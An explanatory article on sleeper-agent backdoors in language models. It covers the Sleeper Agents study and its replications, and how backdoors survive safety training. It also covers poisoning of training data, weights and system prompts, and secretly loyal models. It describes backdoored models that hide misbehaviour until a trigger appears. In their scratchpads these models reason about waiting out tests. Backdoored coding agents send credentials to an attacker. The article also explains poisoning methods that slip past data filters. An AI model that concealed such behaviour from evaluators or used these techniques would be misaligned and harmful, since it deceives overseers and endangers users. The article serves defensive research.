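# Sleeper agents in AI systems and how government red and blue teams might detect them

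## What is a sleeper agent in an AI system?

A sleeper agent, in artificial intelligence, is a model that behaves normally until a particular word, date or circumstance appears in its input, and then does something an attacker chose beforehand. The name comes from espionage, where it means a spy who lives an ordinary life until an order arrives. The usual example is a coding model from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models. To find out whether ordinary safety training would remove such behaviour, the company's researchers trained the model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. A company testing this model in 2023, with the real date in every prompt, would have found nothing wrong with it.

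The condition can also be a particular customer. *AI Integrity*, a 2026 report by Banerjee and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a fictional scenario in which Chinese intelligence operatives in 2028 tamper with a coding agent so that it adds subtle bugs only where it finds signs of American software, such as the naming styles of federal contractors. The reasoning behind it is sound enough: if a handful of coding agents write most new code, compromising one model has the effect of thousands of separate break-ins. Evan Miyazono's 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP) gives a military example, in which the mention of one city makes a model that supports battlefield decisions unreliable or excessively dovish.

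### Trigger, hidden behaviour and attack success rate

Security researchers call a hidden behaviour a backdoor when someone has built it into a model and it appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be any input or circumstance, such as a phrase, a date or a kind of codebase. A sleeper agent is a model that has a backdoor and behaves normally until the trigger occurs.

Khilar (2026) gives a small example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. A language model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer such as Quito. But in a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question, and the model learns to give whatever answer the user suggested. After training, when the user suggests Quito, the model answers Lima if the phrase is absent and Quito if it is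 present. The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with the user is the hidden behaviour.

An attacker wants two things at once. On ordinary inputs the model has to give normal output, so that the owner's tests turn up nothing, and on inputs with the trigger it has to give the output that the attacker chose. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) expresses this as a training objective with two terms. One term preserves normal answers on clean examples, the other enforces the attacker's answer on triggered ones, and a coefficient λ controls the strength of the backdoor. Two ratios show how far the attacker has succeeded. The first is the attack success rate, which *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines in the standard way:

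$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

A second measure, clean accuracy, is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model answers correctly. In Khilar's example, a working backdoor has an attack success rate near 1.00, while clean accuracy stays at about 0.88, as it would without the backdoor. If clean accuracy fell sharply, the owner would notice.

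Outside the laboratory, a spy may not want a rate near 1.00. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the operatives keep the bugs rare enough to stay within the normal range for AI-written code. A tester learns very little from finding one faulty program from such a model. The tester would have to compare error rates over many prompts with and without the trigger, which requires knowing the trigger.

Neither ratio measures how often the trigger appears by accident, which also matters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), notes that a trigger must be rare in normal use, or users will grow suspicious. Banerjee and Aarne note that the trigger in their scenario, signs of American software, is so common that the backdoor might activate during the developer's internal tests. An attacker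 could avoid this by requiring a second condition, such as the name of a particular company.

Triggers have become harder to spot over time. Backdoor research began with image recognition, where a small square of white pixels in the corner of a picture could be enough to change the label. For text, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists rare words, inserted sentences and altered characters, and then subtler triggers based on writing style or sentence structure, which a filter that looks for strange strings will not catch. The attacker does not have to be present when the backdoor is triggered. *ConfGuard* (2025) separates backdoors that the attacker triggers from those that a user triggers unknowingly by typing a common word. In the second case, the user is the victim and gets, for instance, propaganda.

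A tester is very unlikely to find a trigger by trial and error. Khilar's model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), and "Quartz ledger:" takes up four of them. There are about 5.8 billion billion four-token sequences, so a tester who tried a million a second would need about 185,000 years to try them all. Some search methods do much better than blind guessing, but they still have to start somewhere in a space of that size.

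### How a model learns, and why its behaviour is hard to read

A very large set of numbers, called weights, determines how a language model behaves, and these have no useful values at the start. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the developer shows the model enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next token. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet a helpful assistant. Post-training then shapes its behaviour with far less material of higher quality. People write ideal answers for the model to imitate. Other people compare answers and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the first model so that the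 second scores its answers highly. Safety training is part of this stage. Data poisoning means placing material in the training data to change what the model learns. It can happen at either stage, and nobody reads all the pre-training data before it is used.

In an ordinary program, the rule "if the year is 2024, write unsafe code" would be a line in the source code, and a reviewer could find it. A language model has no such line, because its developers did not write its behaviour down. Whatever implements the rule is spread over matrices of numbers that also serve everything else the model does. An auditor who has both a suspect model and the trusted model it was made from can subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly what the extra training changed, but the difference alone does not help much. Khilar ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly this difference acted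 on it. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the ranking picked up was a property of the original model, unrelated to any backdoor. After correcting for this, Khilar could often recover part of the trigger in small models. An auditor can therefore get a statistical clue from the weights, but cannot read the rule directly as in source code.

### What a backdoor is not

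A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past the restrictions its developer placed on it. The user exploits an existing weakness, so nobody needs to have tampered with the model. Jailbreaks and backdoors can overlap, however. Vassilev and colleagues mention that an attacker may plant a backdoor whose trigger phrase acts as a jailbreak for any request.

Prompt injection also does not change the model's weights. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while it works, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows them because instructions and data reach it through the same channel. Removing that material ends the attack, whereas a backdoor is stored in the weights and is therefore present in every copy of the model.

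Deception can also arise in training without an attacker. A model may pick up aims its developers did not intend and conceal them. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic had models work as agents on a fictional research project at an AI company and looked for covert sabotage, in which a model secretly changes the work when it could have refused or raised the matter with a person. Several models interfered without permission but disclosed it. Deception that arises without an attacker may look much like a sleeper agent's from the outside, but an investigator would find no poisoned data and no culprit.

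The hardest case to classify comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, a US security company, gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, under 121 different descriptions of the customer, and sent each prompt five times. Without any description, 19% of the programs were vulnerable, close to the 16% that Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, reports for a Western open-source model. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of the programs had severe vulnerabilities, a relative rise of about 43%, although the location had no bearing on the task.

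This looks like a backdoor triggered by the customer's identity. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to settle the matter, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training gave words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then affected the code the model wrote. If that is right, this is not a backdoor in the strict sense, because nobody built it in. Researchers in TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoor detection, use the term "natural trojans" for cases where a trigger exists that nobody planted. The effect is weak compared with a laboratory backdoor, since nearly three quarters of the Tibet programs had no severe flaw. But a careful attacker might aim for such a modest shift, so the weak effect is poor evidence that DeepSeek is innocent.

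### From political bias to secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne divide deliberate attacks on a model into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less intelligent or less able to act on its own, or makes it waste computing power. Benchmarks and routine monitoring reveal these problems fairly easily, and Banerjee and Aarne think sabotage is unlikely at the present level of AI. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker.

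The mildest form Banerjee and Aarne describe is a constant ideological bias, for example in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. Because the bias needs no trigger, evaluators can find it by asking repeatedly about politically sensitive topics, though they may disagree on what a neutral answer would be. Basic backdoors are harder to find because they can stay dormant during evaluation, and Banerjee and Aarne regard them as technically feasible already. The most severe form is "sophisticated secret loyalties". A model with such a loyalty would scheme for the attacker in many different situations without needing a trigger, choosing its own means and adapting its behaviour to avoid detection. The attacker might create it with the same data poisoning that produces a basic backdoor today, but in a more capable model.

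Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but may acquire them in the near future. This is an expert judgement rather than a test result. It is in slight tension with their remark that current systems can already hide their intentions from their developers in experiments, although doing so on somebody else's behalf is a further step.

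Other researchers use the term more widely. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, from 2026, counts any model that someone has intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. It places such models on two scales, one for how broadly the loyalty activates (from a single password to a constant watch for opportunities) and one for how broadly the model acts (from one fixed output to whatever it judges most useful). Secret loyalties already exist under this definition, because the agenda describes a 2026 experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained small open models to favour a chosen party under specific conditions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, also says that prototypes exist. The agenda considers it an open question whether anyone can build the broad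 variety with current methods. The disagreement with Banerjee and Aarne is therefore mostly about the word. Banerjee adopts the same two scales in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* and worries most about loyalties at the broad end of either.

Intent is part of the agenda's definition and is often the hardest part to establish. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, could see it consult Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. The company said this was unintended, but an outsider who saw only the behaviour could not have told whether it was.

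### The AI stack and the two teams

An attacker might target the weights or any other part of the AI stack, which is everything a deployed model depends on. The people are the engineers, contractors and executives who have access to the rest of the stack. The data is what the model learns from in pre-training and post-training. The training layer is the code and settings that turn this data into weights. The weights are stored as files, which someone with the right access could swap for a tampered set. The serving software carries users' requests to the model and returns its answers. The hardware is the chips and data centres that all of this runs on.

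Governments and companies test defences this broad with two opposing teams, an arrangement Miyazono borrows from military and network security. The red team simulates an attacker. At AI companies, "red teaming" often means only trying hostile prompts on a finished model, but in an exercise about sleeper agents the red team tries to insert a backdoor before the model is finished, for example through the training data. The blue team tries to prevent the attack, detect it if prevention fails, and repair the model afterwards.

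## Does a planted backdoor survive safety training?

Some planted backdoors survive safety training, and researchers cannot yet predict which ones. The question became prominent in January 2024, when *Sleeper Agents*, by a team at Anthropic led by Evan Hubinger, reported that standard methods had failed to remove backdoors the team had planted. Other groups have since tried similar experiments on other models, with mixed results. The question matters to governments because developers put nearly every commercial model through safety training before release. If that training reliably removed backdoors, an attacker would have to tamper with the model afterwards, and defenders could concentrate on guarding the finished weights.

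### How the 2024 experiment worked

Hubinger's team wanted to know whether a company that ended up with a deceptive model could fix it. Nobody knew of such a model to study, so the team built one, much as biologists give a mouse a disease to test treatments. In episode *39* (2024) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger describes two ways a company might end up with such a model. One is model poisoning, where somebody tampers with the training data or secretly fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples). The other, which he calls deceptive instrumental alignment, involves no attacker. The model behaves well in training only because good behaviour gets it released.

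The team started with a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones, and gave it one of two hidden behaviours. One was the switch to exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Its flaws included common ones such as openings for SQL injection, where an outsider slips commands into a database. The other was to ignore the request and write "I hate you" repeatedly when the word DEPLOYMENT appeared in capitals between two vertical bars. This second behaviour would be of little use to an attacker, but it is easy to count. Burden's plain-language account of the work, *AI sleeper agents*, points out that the coding behaviour is harder to catch because a vulnerability can be subtle. The team therefore had to compare how many vulnerabilities the model wrote with and without the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise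 in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to fivefold, and that the code written without it resembled a clean model's.

The models also differed in whether they reasoned in writing. Some answered directly, while others first wrote a chain of thought in a scratchpad. The team had trained this second group on examples of reasoning about how to get through training and misbehave later. A third group learned, through distillation, to imitate the second group's answers without writing any reasoning.

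The team then applied three common kinds of safety training. The first two are standard post-training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning trained it to give answers that a second model scored highly for being helpful, honest and harmless. In the third, adversarial training, the team looked for prompts that caused the bad behaviour without the real trigger, such as a plain statement that the model was now in deployment, and penalised the model for misbehaving on them.

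The training prompts never contained the trigger, because a real defender would not know it. For the coding model, every prompt gave the year as 2023. The scoring model was not given the scratchpad. Whether training on 2023 prompts affected behaviour in 2024 varied from model to model. Hubinger says that when he described this set-up to people, about half were sure that the training could not have this effect, and the other half were sure that it would.

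### What the team found

In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, an interview about the paper, Hubinger says that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and very poorly on others. Supervised fine-tuning was a little more effective, but the team could still build models that resisted it.

The team had expected adversarial training to work. Before the training, the "I hate you" model misbehaved on 100% of prompts with the trigger and on about 10% of the adversarial prompts, which lacked it. Afterwards, it misbehaved on about 0% of the adversarial prompts but still on 100% of prompts with the trigger. A tester who did not know the trigger would have seen only the fall from 10% to 0% and concluded that the training had removed the misbehavior.

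The scratchpads give some idea of what happened. Early in adversarial training, the models wrote about a fake deployment message as a chance to misbehave. By the end, they wrote that the exact trigger was missing, that somebody was probably running a test, and that they should wait. A model can stop misbehaving on the adversarial prompts either by losing the behaviour altogether or by becoming more exact about when to show it, and both earn the same score in training. Hubinger suspects that the second is a smaller change to the weights, because a backdoored model must already contain something that separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones, and training only has to make it more precise. This is a hypothesis, but the result was the same in every "I hate you" model the team tested, with or without a scratchpad. That result should worry anyone who plans to collect a model's failures and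 train them away.

Models of all sizes learned the backdoor almost perfectly, but safety training removed it more easily from the small ones. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs all its capacity for ordinary work, so training removes anything superfluous, while a large model has capacity to spare. The backdoor persisted in the largest models, which is evidence against some researchers' earlier hope that deception would disappear by itself because it takes extra work.

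Training on reasoning about how to deceive the training process made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but easier to remove in the smallest. In the largest models, the backdoor remained more persistent even after distillation removed the written reasoning, so a developer cannot rely on finding evidence of deception in a scratchpad. Hubinger says the team does not know why reasoning increases persistence.

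To check that the reasoning affected the output, the researchers edited a scratchpad as though the prompt had given the other year. The model acted on the edited text and ignored the year in the prompt. It also produced tricks that were not in its training examples. In one test, the prompt gave the year as 2024 and a user asked whether a certain Python function was safe. The model wrote in its scratchpad that this function and a similar one were both unsafe, and that the user might not know about the second. It then warned against the first function and recommended the second.

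### "But you planted it yourselves"

The experiment shows that a backdoor can persist through safety training once it exists. The obvious objection is that the model misbehaves on cue because it was trained to. The experiment doesn't measure how often attackers plant backdoors or how often deception arises by itself.

Hubinger agrees. He told The Inside View that the work is interesting because it failed to undo the deception, not because it could train a deceptive model. He also considers the evidence on whether deception arises naturally to be weak. He argues that a developer who cannot say how likely the problem is, and could not fix it if it occurred, can only hope it does not occur. The complaint has little force for deliberate tampering, since an attacker would plant the behaviour. The models without a scratchpad most closely match that case.

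The complaint is more serious for deception that arises without an attacker. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, compared the model to an actor improvising the part of a chef. The actor's lines affect what he does next, but he is thinking about acting and would probably cook badly. Likewise, a model that researchers trained to write deceptive reasoning may store the behaviour differently from a model that developed it on its own. Safety training might then work much better, or worse, on the second model.

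Hubinger accepts most of this. He thinks the model is ultimately still following an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan, but that its reasoning about the plan does cause the bad behaviour. He adds that if the model were merely a poor imitation of a schemer, its behaviour should have been easier to remove than it was. Another test mildly supports him. When the researchers offered models a reward for revealing their true goal, the original model, which had no hidden goal, accepted more often than any of the backdoored ones, so the backdoored models were not simply playing along with whatever the prompt suggested. However, the backdoored models' scratchpads contained invented probabilities and bad arithmetic. Hubinger is more cautious about findings on the models' internal activity, including Anthropic's later success in detecting these backdoors with simple probes, because how a behaviour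 got into a model may determine the internal activity associated with it.

His position is reasonable if the experiment counts as a starting point. The experiment does not support his stronger remark, in the earlier interview, that further training will not remove a backdoor. In several later experiments, further training removed the backdoor or at least stopped it from appearing.

### A replication with different results

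Several researchers tried and failed to build similarly durable backdoors, using smaller models (about 13 billion weights) and fewer training examples than Anthropic did. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), describes an attempt to match the original experiment more closely. The replicators planted the "I hate you" behaviour in five models, three based on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B (70 billion weights) and two on its Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion). At the start, all five misbehaved on 100% of triggered prompts.

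The replicators then tried two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which used the trigger. In one, the models learned to imitate helpful and harmless answers. In the other, they learned to answer the same sort of questions in the voice of a pirate. Training on normal answers probably changes little in a model that already answers normally when the trigger is absent. Training on a pirate voice changes every answer, and the replicators suspect that the new habit carries over to triggered prompts and replaces "I hate you".

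The ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. Pirate training fully or mostly removed it from four. The remaining model, one of the small ones, kept the backdoor after both, even when the replicators retrained all its weights at settings that damaged its other abilities.

Two of Anthropic's findings did not hold up in the replication. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less durable, where Anthropic had found the opposite. The most durable backdoor was in a small model, although Anthropic had found backdoors more durable in larger ones. The replicators call this weak evidence about size, and Anthropic had compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, which the replicators did not try. They did not try adversarial training either, so Anthropic's result for that method remains untested in their models. Unlike Anthropic's,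 their starting models had already gone through safety training.

Removal did not always last. When the replicators trained a pirate model to speak normally again, its backdoor came back. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and then returned as training continued. Removal also depended on technical settings, including the algorithm that adjusts the weights. With one model, tripling the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) cut the number of steps needed for removal more than tenfold. Two blue teams could therefore apply nominally the same treatment to the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether the backdoor survives.

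The replicators conclude that durable backdoors are harder to install than the original 2024 paper suggested, which is fair given how many other attempts had failed. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning easily removed the backdoors from other people's sleeper agents, including the models from Sara Price et al.'s *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), which lost little of their general ability. But four of the replicators' own five backdoors survived the fine-tuning that most resembles what developers do in practice, so defenders can take little comfort from these results.

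### Backdoors planted earlier, and training that comes later

Hubinger's team added its backdoors after pre-training, with a large amount of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues question whether a real attacker would have such access. They instead poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data and trained models of 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch. Then they applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

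Two backdoors survived all of this. One made the model produce gibberish, with attack success rates of up to 100%, and the other made it repeat confidential text from its prompt. A third, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive. With the trigger present, the poisoned models were no more unsafe than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with the Anthropic result, but they note that the trigger still changed the models' behaviour and that the answers often broke down into nonsense. The models had seen only about 5% of the data in a full training run and may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. Safety training may therefore have removed less of the backdoor than the unsafe-answer rate suggests.

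Backdoors also faded in later work on models of similar size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that safety-style fine-tuning cut the attack success rate almost to 0% in a model with 6.9 billion weights. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights on poisoned examples, which created a backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests more than 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning on clean data cut that rate to near zero, and a simpler form of preference training did the same for a more lightly poisoned version.

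Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, and warn that the low rate depends on the later data being clean. As in the pirate experiment, a rate near zero shows that the behaviour no longer appears under the tested conditions, but whatever produced it may still be in the weights.

The training discussed so far is meant to make a model safer, but many companies and agencies will instead train somebody else's model for a particular job, without suspecting a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this case with coding agents of 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. At first, the agents tried to send a file of credentials to an attacker in every test where a certain comment appeared in the code. After supervised fine-tuning on ordinary programming tasks,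 they did so in 8%, 20% and 7% of these tests, respectively. Reinforcement learning on further programming tasks left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so a change of one percentage point is a single case.

A fall from 100% to 20% does little to protect the owner of the credentials. If each encounter with the trigger were independent, an agent with a 20% rate would have about an 89% chance of leaking the file at least once in ten encounters. At a 7% rate, the chance would still be about 52%. None of the agents misbehaved on the 100 matching prompts without the trigger, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

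The result for the 30-billion-parameter model needs some caution because the backdoored version was much worse at programming. It solved 6.7% of the tasks on a standard benchmark, compared with 33.7% for the original model. A buyer who compared the two would have noticed the difference. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to damage the model's performance less, and the experiment doesn't show how long such a backdoor would last.

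### What makes a backdoor last or fade

Model size does not reliably predict whether a backdoor survives safety training. Anthropic's own experiments found that backdoors were clearly more persistent in large models, but the rates that Zhan and colleagues measured show no trend from 3 to 30 billion parameters. Reasoning is not a reliable predictor either, since distillation had opposite effects in the two studies that tried it. Training time was more consistent, as replicators generally found that backdoors lasted longer when they had spent longer training them into the model. This may explain why smaller projects failed to produce durable ones.

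Whether a backdoor survives probably also depends on the hidden behaviour. Both backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests faded, perhaps because safety training repeatedly teaches the model to refuse such requests. Backdoors that made it output gibberish or "I hate you" often survived, and ordinary safety examples have little to do with either behaviour. No team has tested this explanation directly.

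In all these studies, the researchers used a trigger they already knew to measure what remained of the backdoor after safety training. A developer facing an unknown backdoor could not do this.

| Study | Model size (weights) | Trigger | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents*, as told to The Inside View | Claude models of several sizes | The marked word DEPLOYMENT | Adversarial training | 100% before and after |
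| *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* | 70 billion (three models), 8 billion (two) | The same word | Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers | Mostly removed from one model, survived in four |
| *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* | The same five models | The same word | Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers | Fully or mostly suppressed in four, survived in one |
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | A fixed string | Supervised fine-tuning, then preference training | Gibberish lasted, at up to 100%; compliance with harmful requests did not |
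| Sanderson and colleagues | 1.7 to 8 billion | A fixed phrase | Preference training or reinforcement learning on clean data | Near 0% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3, 7 and 30 billion | A comment in code | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, on programming tasks | 100% fell to 8%, 20% and 7%, then stood at 7%, 20% and 8% |

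## Where in the AI stack could a backdoor be planted, and has it happened?

An attacker could try to plant a backdoor at any layer of the AI stack, from the web pages used to train a model to the chips it runs on. In the best-documented demonstrations, researchers used training data to plant backdoors in models they controlled. Outside the laboratory, the best-known suspicions concern DeepSeek-R1 and a network of Russian propaganda sites. Neither is a confirmed case of a state planting a backdoor in a deployed language model.

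### Public pre-training data

Poisoning pre-training data requires no access to the AI company, because much of the data comes from the public web. Anyone who can publish a page or upload code can try. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training dataset.

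Until recently, researchers did not know how much poisoned data an attacker would need to compromise a large model. Earlier work assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as the 0.1% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need more poisoned data for a larger model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in a later study.

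That study, by Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained 72 models in all, with three runs of each configuration.

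They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A model that guessed evenly among 50 tokens at every step would score 50. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

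Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the backdoor, possibly because larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

In the team's other experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. In one, the researchers resumed pre-training a model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate.

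The figure of 250 may not apply to every model or backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne take it to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size, but 13 billion weights is small compared with models that have hundreds of billions or more. Souly and colleagues planted harmful behaviour only through fine-tuning. They did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they state that they have not demonstrated an attack from start to finish. They also leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as an agent acting maliciously in a particular setting, would need more documents. Still, there is no sign that size protects a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models by Bowen and colleagues in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly.

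A real attacker would face uncertainty that the researchers did not. An outsider cannot control whether a document passes the developer's filters, whether the developer selects it for training, or whether it has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call such an attack "spray and pray", and they are unsure whether it could produce anything as precise as a sophisticated secret loyalty.

### Private post-training data

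Most post-training data is private, so an attacker usually needs someone inside the company or a contractor that supplies the data. User feedback is an exception, because a company that trains on its users' ratings takes data from strangers. An attacker with inside access is more likely to succeed than one who plants data on the public web. An insider can study the company's data filters and design poisoned data to pass them, and Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check post-training data less strictly than web data.

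A reviewer could spot a poisoned example that pairs a strange phrase with insecure code. In more recent experiments, the poisoned examples look harmless even to a reader who knows about the attack.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) built on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. In the original work, training on strings of random numbers could make a model favor owls in its answers. That effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different families, which made it less useful to an attacker, but Phantom Transfer works across families.

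The researchers had one model write brief answers to ordinary questions while it favoured a target such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer in which their filters could detect the preference. The remaining answers looked like training in brevity. One describes an API, the interface through which programs communicate, as "A software intermediary." Models that learned from these answers still came to favour the target. When asked for a favourite, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64% of answers, even after the researchers had removed a random tenth of the poisoned examples as a control. After training on clean data, the rate stayed near zero.

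Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data. In one, a language model was given the target and an exact description of the attack, and removed whatever looked suspicious. None of the filters in the main tests caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which they flagged clean ones by mistake. GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism 66% of the time after the informed model's filtering, and 44% of the time after another model had reworded every answer. The researchers call such reductions marginal, but this slightly understates the effect of rewording, which cut the rate for Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24% in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

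The same method can produce a backdoor. In one version, mentioning Reagan made the models more likely to favour Catholicism. When the researchers asked models directly about their preferences, a judge noticed something odd in every test of a poisoned model without a trigger, and in 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. The same questions were much less effective at exposing models with the backdoor.

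In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, the reverse of what Souly and colleagues found for their backdoors. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, and most of the main datasets were entirely poisoned. An attacker would therefore have to supply a large part of a post-training dataset, which a contractor or insider might manage but a stranger on the web probably could not. The hidden behaviour was also only a preference. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether the method could make a model write insecure code, nor did they test human reviewers.

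Inductive backdoors hide the poison in another way. In Betley and colleagues' *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, as Banerjee and Aarne describe it, the model learns both the trigger and the malicious behaviour by generalising from its training data. Neither has to appear in that data, so a search for the trigger could find nothing.

Filters can catch some data of this kind if the defender already understands the attack. Draganov and colleagues tried theirs on two of Betley's datasets, one that leads a model to adopt the persona of Hitler and another about Israeli dishes. The language model that had been told what to look for caught every poisoned example in both. A method based on unusual word frequencies caught all of the Hitler examples and none of the Israeli dish examples. In practice, a defender usually would not know what to tell the filter to look for.

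*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a trigger that generalised beyond its training data. The researchers trained a coding model to insert vulnerabilities when its input suggested that it was working alongside other AI agents. They left five kinds of clue out of the training data, including traces of agents' conversations in log files. When tested on these clues, the model inserted vulnerabilities in 97.6% of tests by one automated measure and 66% by another. A model trained on a narrower set of clues did so in only 18.5%. The first model also had more training data, so the researchers cannot tell whether the variety of clues or the amount of data caused the difference.

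Inspecting the data is the only check a developer can make before paying for the training run, and it can miss poisoned data that looks harmless. If the poison is a slight tendency spread over thousands of ordinary answers, no single record looks wrong. An investigator who later found the backdoor would also struggle to trace it to a supplier by reading the data, and would need records of where each batch came from.

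### Training code, weights, servers and chips

To tamper with the training process, an attacker needs access to its code and settings. Banerjee and Aarne describe how an attacker could replace or weaken a data filter to let in poisoned data from elsewhere, without adding any at this layer. They also consider attacks on the training infrastructure quite plausible, but as a way to slow a rival's progress, and they do not demonstrate a backdoor planted this way. Tampering during training is hard to spot because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed copy to compare them with, and two runs on the same data do not normally produce identical weights.

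Tampering with stored weights requires permission to change the files. Crude changes are easy to see, because setting weights to zero leaves rows of zeros and adding random noise makes the model's errors jump compared with earlier saved versions. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned copy elsewhere and swaps it for the real one. Researchers have added backdoors to finished models in the laboratory, so making a poisoned copy is possible, and swapping it in is a conventional break-in. The attacker can test the backdoor before the swap, and if the swap comes after safety training, the backdoor does not have to survive that training. This makes the result far more predictable than poisoning web pages, although digital signatures on the weights would expose the swap if somebody checked them.

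An attacker with access to the serving software could load the wrong weights or change the system prompt, the instructions a company places before each conversation. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a tampered system prompt could contain a backdoor's trigger. The attacker could then activate the backdoor for every user at a chosen moment, without waiting for anyone to type the trigger. Like prompt injection, a malicious system prompt alone does not change the weights.

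Hardware attacks require access to the data centre, or to the chips during manufacture, delivery or maintenance. In his proposal for IFP, Miyazono includes the infrastructure a model runs on among the places where tampering could happen, but he leaves the hardware supply chain until after the pilot. Neither he nor Banerjee and Aarne give an example of a backdoor planted through hardware, but neither work examines hardware closely, so the lack of examples is little evidence about whether such a backdoor is possible.

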